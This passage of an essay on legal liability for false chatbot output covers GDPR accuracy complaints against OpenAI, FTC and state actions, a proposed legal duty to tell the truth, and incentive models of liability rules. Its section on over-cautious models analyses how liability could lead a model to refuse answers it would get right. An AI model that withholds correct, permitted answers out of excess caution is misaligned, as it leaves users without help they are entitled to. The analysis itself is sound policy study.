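The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and an organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are not. People can demand the correction of even a minor error about them, such as a wrong birthday, without proving damage to their reputation or any other loss.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI that test this rule. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block information about the person. The second, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. ChatGPT had invented the story, but it got the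 number and sex of his children and the name of his home town right. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer told the story, but noyb argued that the model might still contain the false data.

These complaints show why the regulation is hard to apply to language models. It relies on a record that someone can find and change, but a model may hold no record of a murder, only patterns that make such a story a plausible continuation, and it may produce a different story next time. Blocking a name is technically easier but crude. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of writing certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The block also suppressed true statements about him and statements about anyone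 who shared his name.

The regulation protects only living people. LG München I noted that the Munich publishers could not use it because they were companies. The tenant could not use it either, because the false deadline was not information about her.

### Consumer protection

A government agency can act on behalf of many people whose individual losses are too small to sue over. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive.

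A provider's liability usually depends on how it describes its product. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The order required the company to pay $193,000. The violation was the advertising, so the FTC did not need to show that any particular legal document contained an error.

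Two larger actions are under way. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which could include records of harmful false answers, but the investigation is not specifically about accuracy. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued it in October. According to Tech Policy Press, the suits allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. These allegations concern false output, though a court could decide them by comparing OpenAI's promises with ChatGPT's general behaviour.

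This route could apply to a provider that advertised its assistant as a reliable source of legal deadlines, but it would not apply to one that promised little. A company can therefore comply by promising less instead of making its answers more accurate, although modest advertising would at least give users a better idea of when to check.

### The proposal for a duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked in 2024 whether the law should deal with false output directly. Their paper, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, introduces the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Careless speech differs from a lie or disinformation because nobody needs to intend to deceive. Their argument can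 be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models routinely produce careless speech.
2. Its harm builds up over time. Many small errors and omissions degrade what a society knows and make it more uniform, which threatens science, education and democratic debate.
3. Existing duties to tell the truth apply mainly to particular professions, sectors and public bodies, and rarely to companies that provide general-purpose models.
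4. Therefore, the law should create a duty for these providers, and open, democratic processes should help to determine what it requires.

The first premise was well supported when they wrote, and the audits of news answers and medical references support it for later systems. The best models now make far fewer factual errors, but more than a billion people use chatbots, so even a low error rate produces many false statements.

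There is less direct evidence for the second premise. The growing number of invented references in medical papers shows that errors enter the permanent record, but not that people know less overall, since the same models also correct misconceptions and explain things that readers would not otherwise have looked up. A fair test would compare the beliefs of people who use chatbots with those of similar people who use search engines or books.

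The Munich ruling weakens the third premise a little, because the court, LG München I, held a general-purpose provider responsible for false statements without any new law. But it could do so only because there was an identifiable victim. It also found that the EU's AI Act gave the publishers no claim and only let them complain to a supervisory authority. Errors about deadlines, doses and history usually have no victim until someone relies on them, and by then that person may be unable to prove where the error came from. The law therefore still has a gap, though it is narrower than it was in 2024.

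Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion leaves open how strict the duty should be. No provider could meet a duty to make only true statements. A duty to take reasonable care would resemble the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, which would penalise only falsehoods that an AI system could feasibly have avoided. It would also let a regulator act before anyone was harmed, on a pattern of errors such as citing pages that do not support the text.

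### Objections

#### Free expression

A duty to tell the truth restricts what a company can publish. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal, and refused to treat false statements as unprotected speech merely because they are false. A general duty for chatbots to tell the truth would probably face a similar challenge. Providers can also argue that readers have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it.

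Courts have so far been cautious about the argument that AI output is protected speech. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and Google made this argument in a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the service. Judge Conway replied in 2025 that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). The Munich judges accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression, but gave it little weight because an algorithm produces the overview, which doesn't express anyone's conviction. They treated the overview mainly as a commercial service.

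That reasoning applies better to false accusations than to disputed questions. People use chatbots to explore unpopular arguments, which are no less valuable to them even though the model has no convictions. A duty limited to statements that evidence can prove or disprove, with room for opinion, fiction and attributed views, would avoid most of the conflict.

#### Official definitions of truth

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture whoever judges truth, and a legal duty carries the same risk. Defamation courts already decide which statements are false, but they do so one at a time, after hearing both sides. A regulator that approved answers in advance would have much more influence over what people read. The risk is smaller if the regulator examines only how a provider works, such as whether it tests its citations and corrects reported errors. Wachter, Mittelstadt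 and Russell want democratic processes partly so that neither companies nor officials define truth alone, although a majority can also be wrong.

#### Withdrawal of services

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that no provider can guarantee that every response is right. If higher courts uphold the Munich ruling, Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company has no other product and might leave the country. Techdirt also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects liability to make many uses of AI agents unprofitable.

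Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but according to the judges it did not explain or support the claim. The order covers a list of statements about two companies, and a filter on the finished text might catch them at modest cost. Large damages for every error would be a much stronger reason to withdraw a service. Withdrawal would sometimes be desirable, for instance if a service did more harm than good and survived only because other people bore the harm.

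#### Over-cautious models

Suppose a provider earns b from a right answer and pays D on average for a wrong one. If it thinks only of its own income, it will answer when the probability of being right is above

t = D/(b + D)

This is the same threshold as for a test that penalises errors, with D/b as the penalty. Suppose a right answer is worth $2 to the user but earns the provider 5 cents, and a wrong one does $1 of harm. If only the user's gains and losses count, the model should answer whenever it is at least 33% sure. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would want the model to be at least 95% sure before answering. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, the model had to discard about half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

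In practice, most people who are harmed never sue. If one in twenty received compensation, the average payment would be 5 cents and the threshold 50%. The threshold would fall further if users paid more for a more helpful model. Over-caution is therefore a serious danger mainly where claims are easy to bring and answers earn the provider little. The danger also depends on whether hedging an answer protects a provider as well as refusing to answer.

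### What different rules reward

A fault-based rule makes a provider pay only if it took too little care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. A safe harbour protects a provider from liability if it meets certain conditions, such as removing false statements after a complaint or following a list of precautions.

Suppose that 5 in 100 claims are false and that a checker that costs 20 cents per claim catches 4 of them. Checking 100 claims costs $20, or $5 for each false claim caught. A strictly liable provider will check if a false claim costs it more than $5 on average. It still pays for the fifth false claim, so it also has a reason to look for a better checker. Under a fault-based rule, a court that knew these figures would find a provider careless for not checking if the average harm from a false claim was above $5, but a provider that did check would owe nothing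 for the fifth. If the provider has to act only after complaints, and readers report one in every hundred false claims, it can correct those by hand and need not check the rest.

| Rule | Reason to hedge | Reason to cite | Reason to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Strong if courts accept warnings as care, even general ones | Links suggest care, whether or not anyone tests them | Up to the level courts expect |
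| Strict | Only if the hedge changes what the sentence claims or how people act on it | Only if it prevents errors or helps readers catch them | Whenever checking costs less than the damages it avoids |
| Safe harbour after a complaint | Little | Little | Only for statements that someone has reported |
| Safe harbour for listed precautions | Whatever the list requires | Whatever the list requires | Whatever the list requires |

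Fault-based rules are weaker in practice than the calculation suggests, because courts seldom know what a check would have cost or caught. The plaintiff in *Walters* had difficulty because he could not show that OpenAI did less than its competitors. Under that comparison, a company need not check its answers if no other company does.

Under the stricter rule applied in Munich, a vague hedge did not excuse a damaging claim. One of the two overviews said only that there were "indications" of scams, and the injunction covers that wording too. Such a hedge does not remove the damage. "This warning is about another company with a similar name" would have been safe, but the system has to read the page properly to write that. The quality of citations also mattered, since an irrelevant link counted against Google in Munich, while links that matched the text helped it in Berlin.

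A list of precautions is easier for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce, but it can reward companies for only appearing careful. For example, a company could satisfy a rule that every answer must have sources by adding links that do not support the text. The list would work better if it required results, such as keeping the share of unsupported citations below a maximum in an independent audit.

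The best approach probably applies different rules to correction and damages. A duty to stop repeating a falsehood and correct it can be strict, because it is easy to meet once someone has reported the error, and the person harmed needs the correction whether or not anyone was careless. Damages can depend on fault, with providers required to disclose their error rates and the checks they ran so that claimants can prove fault. German law already separates the two in roughly this way, but it does not require that disclosure.
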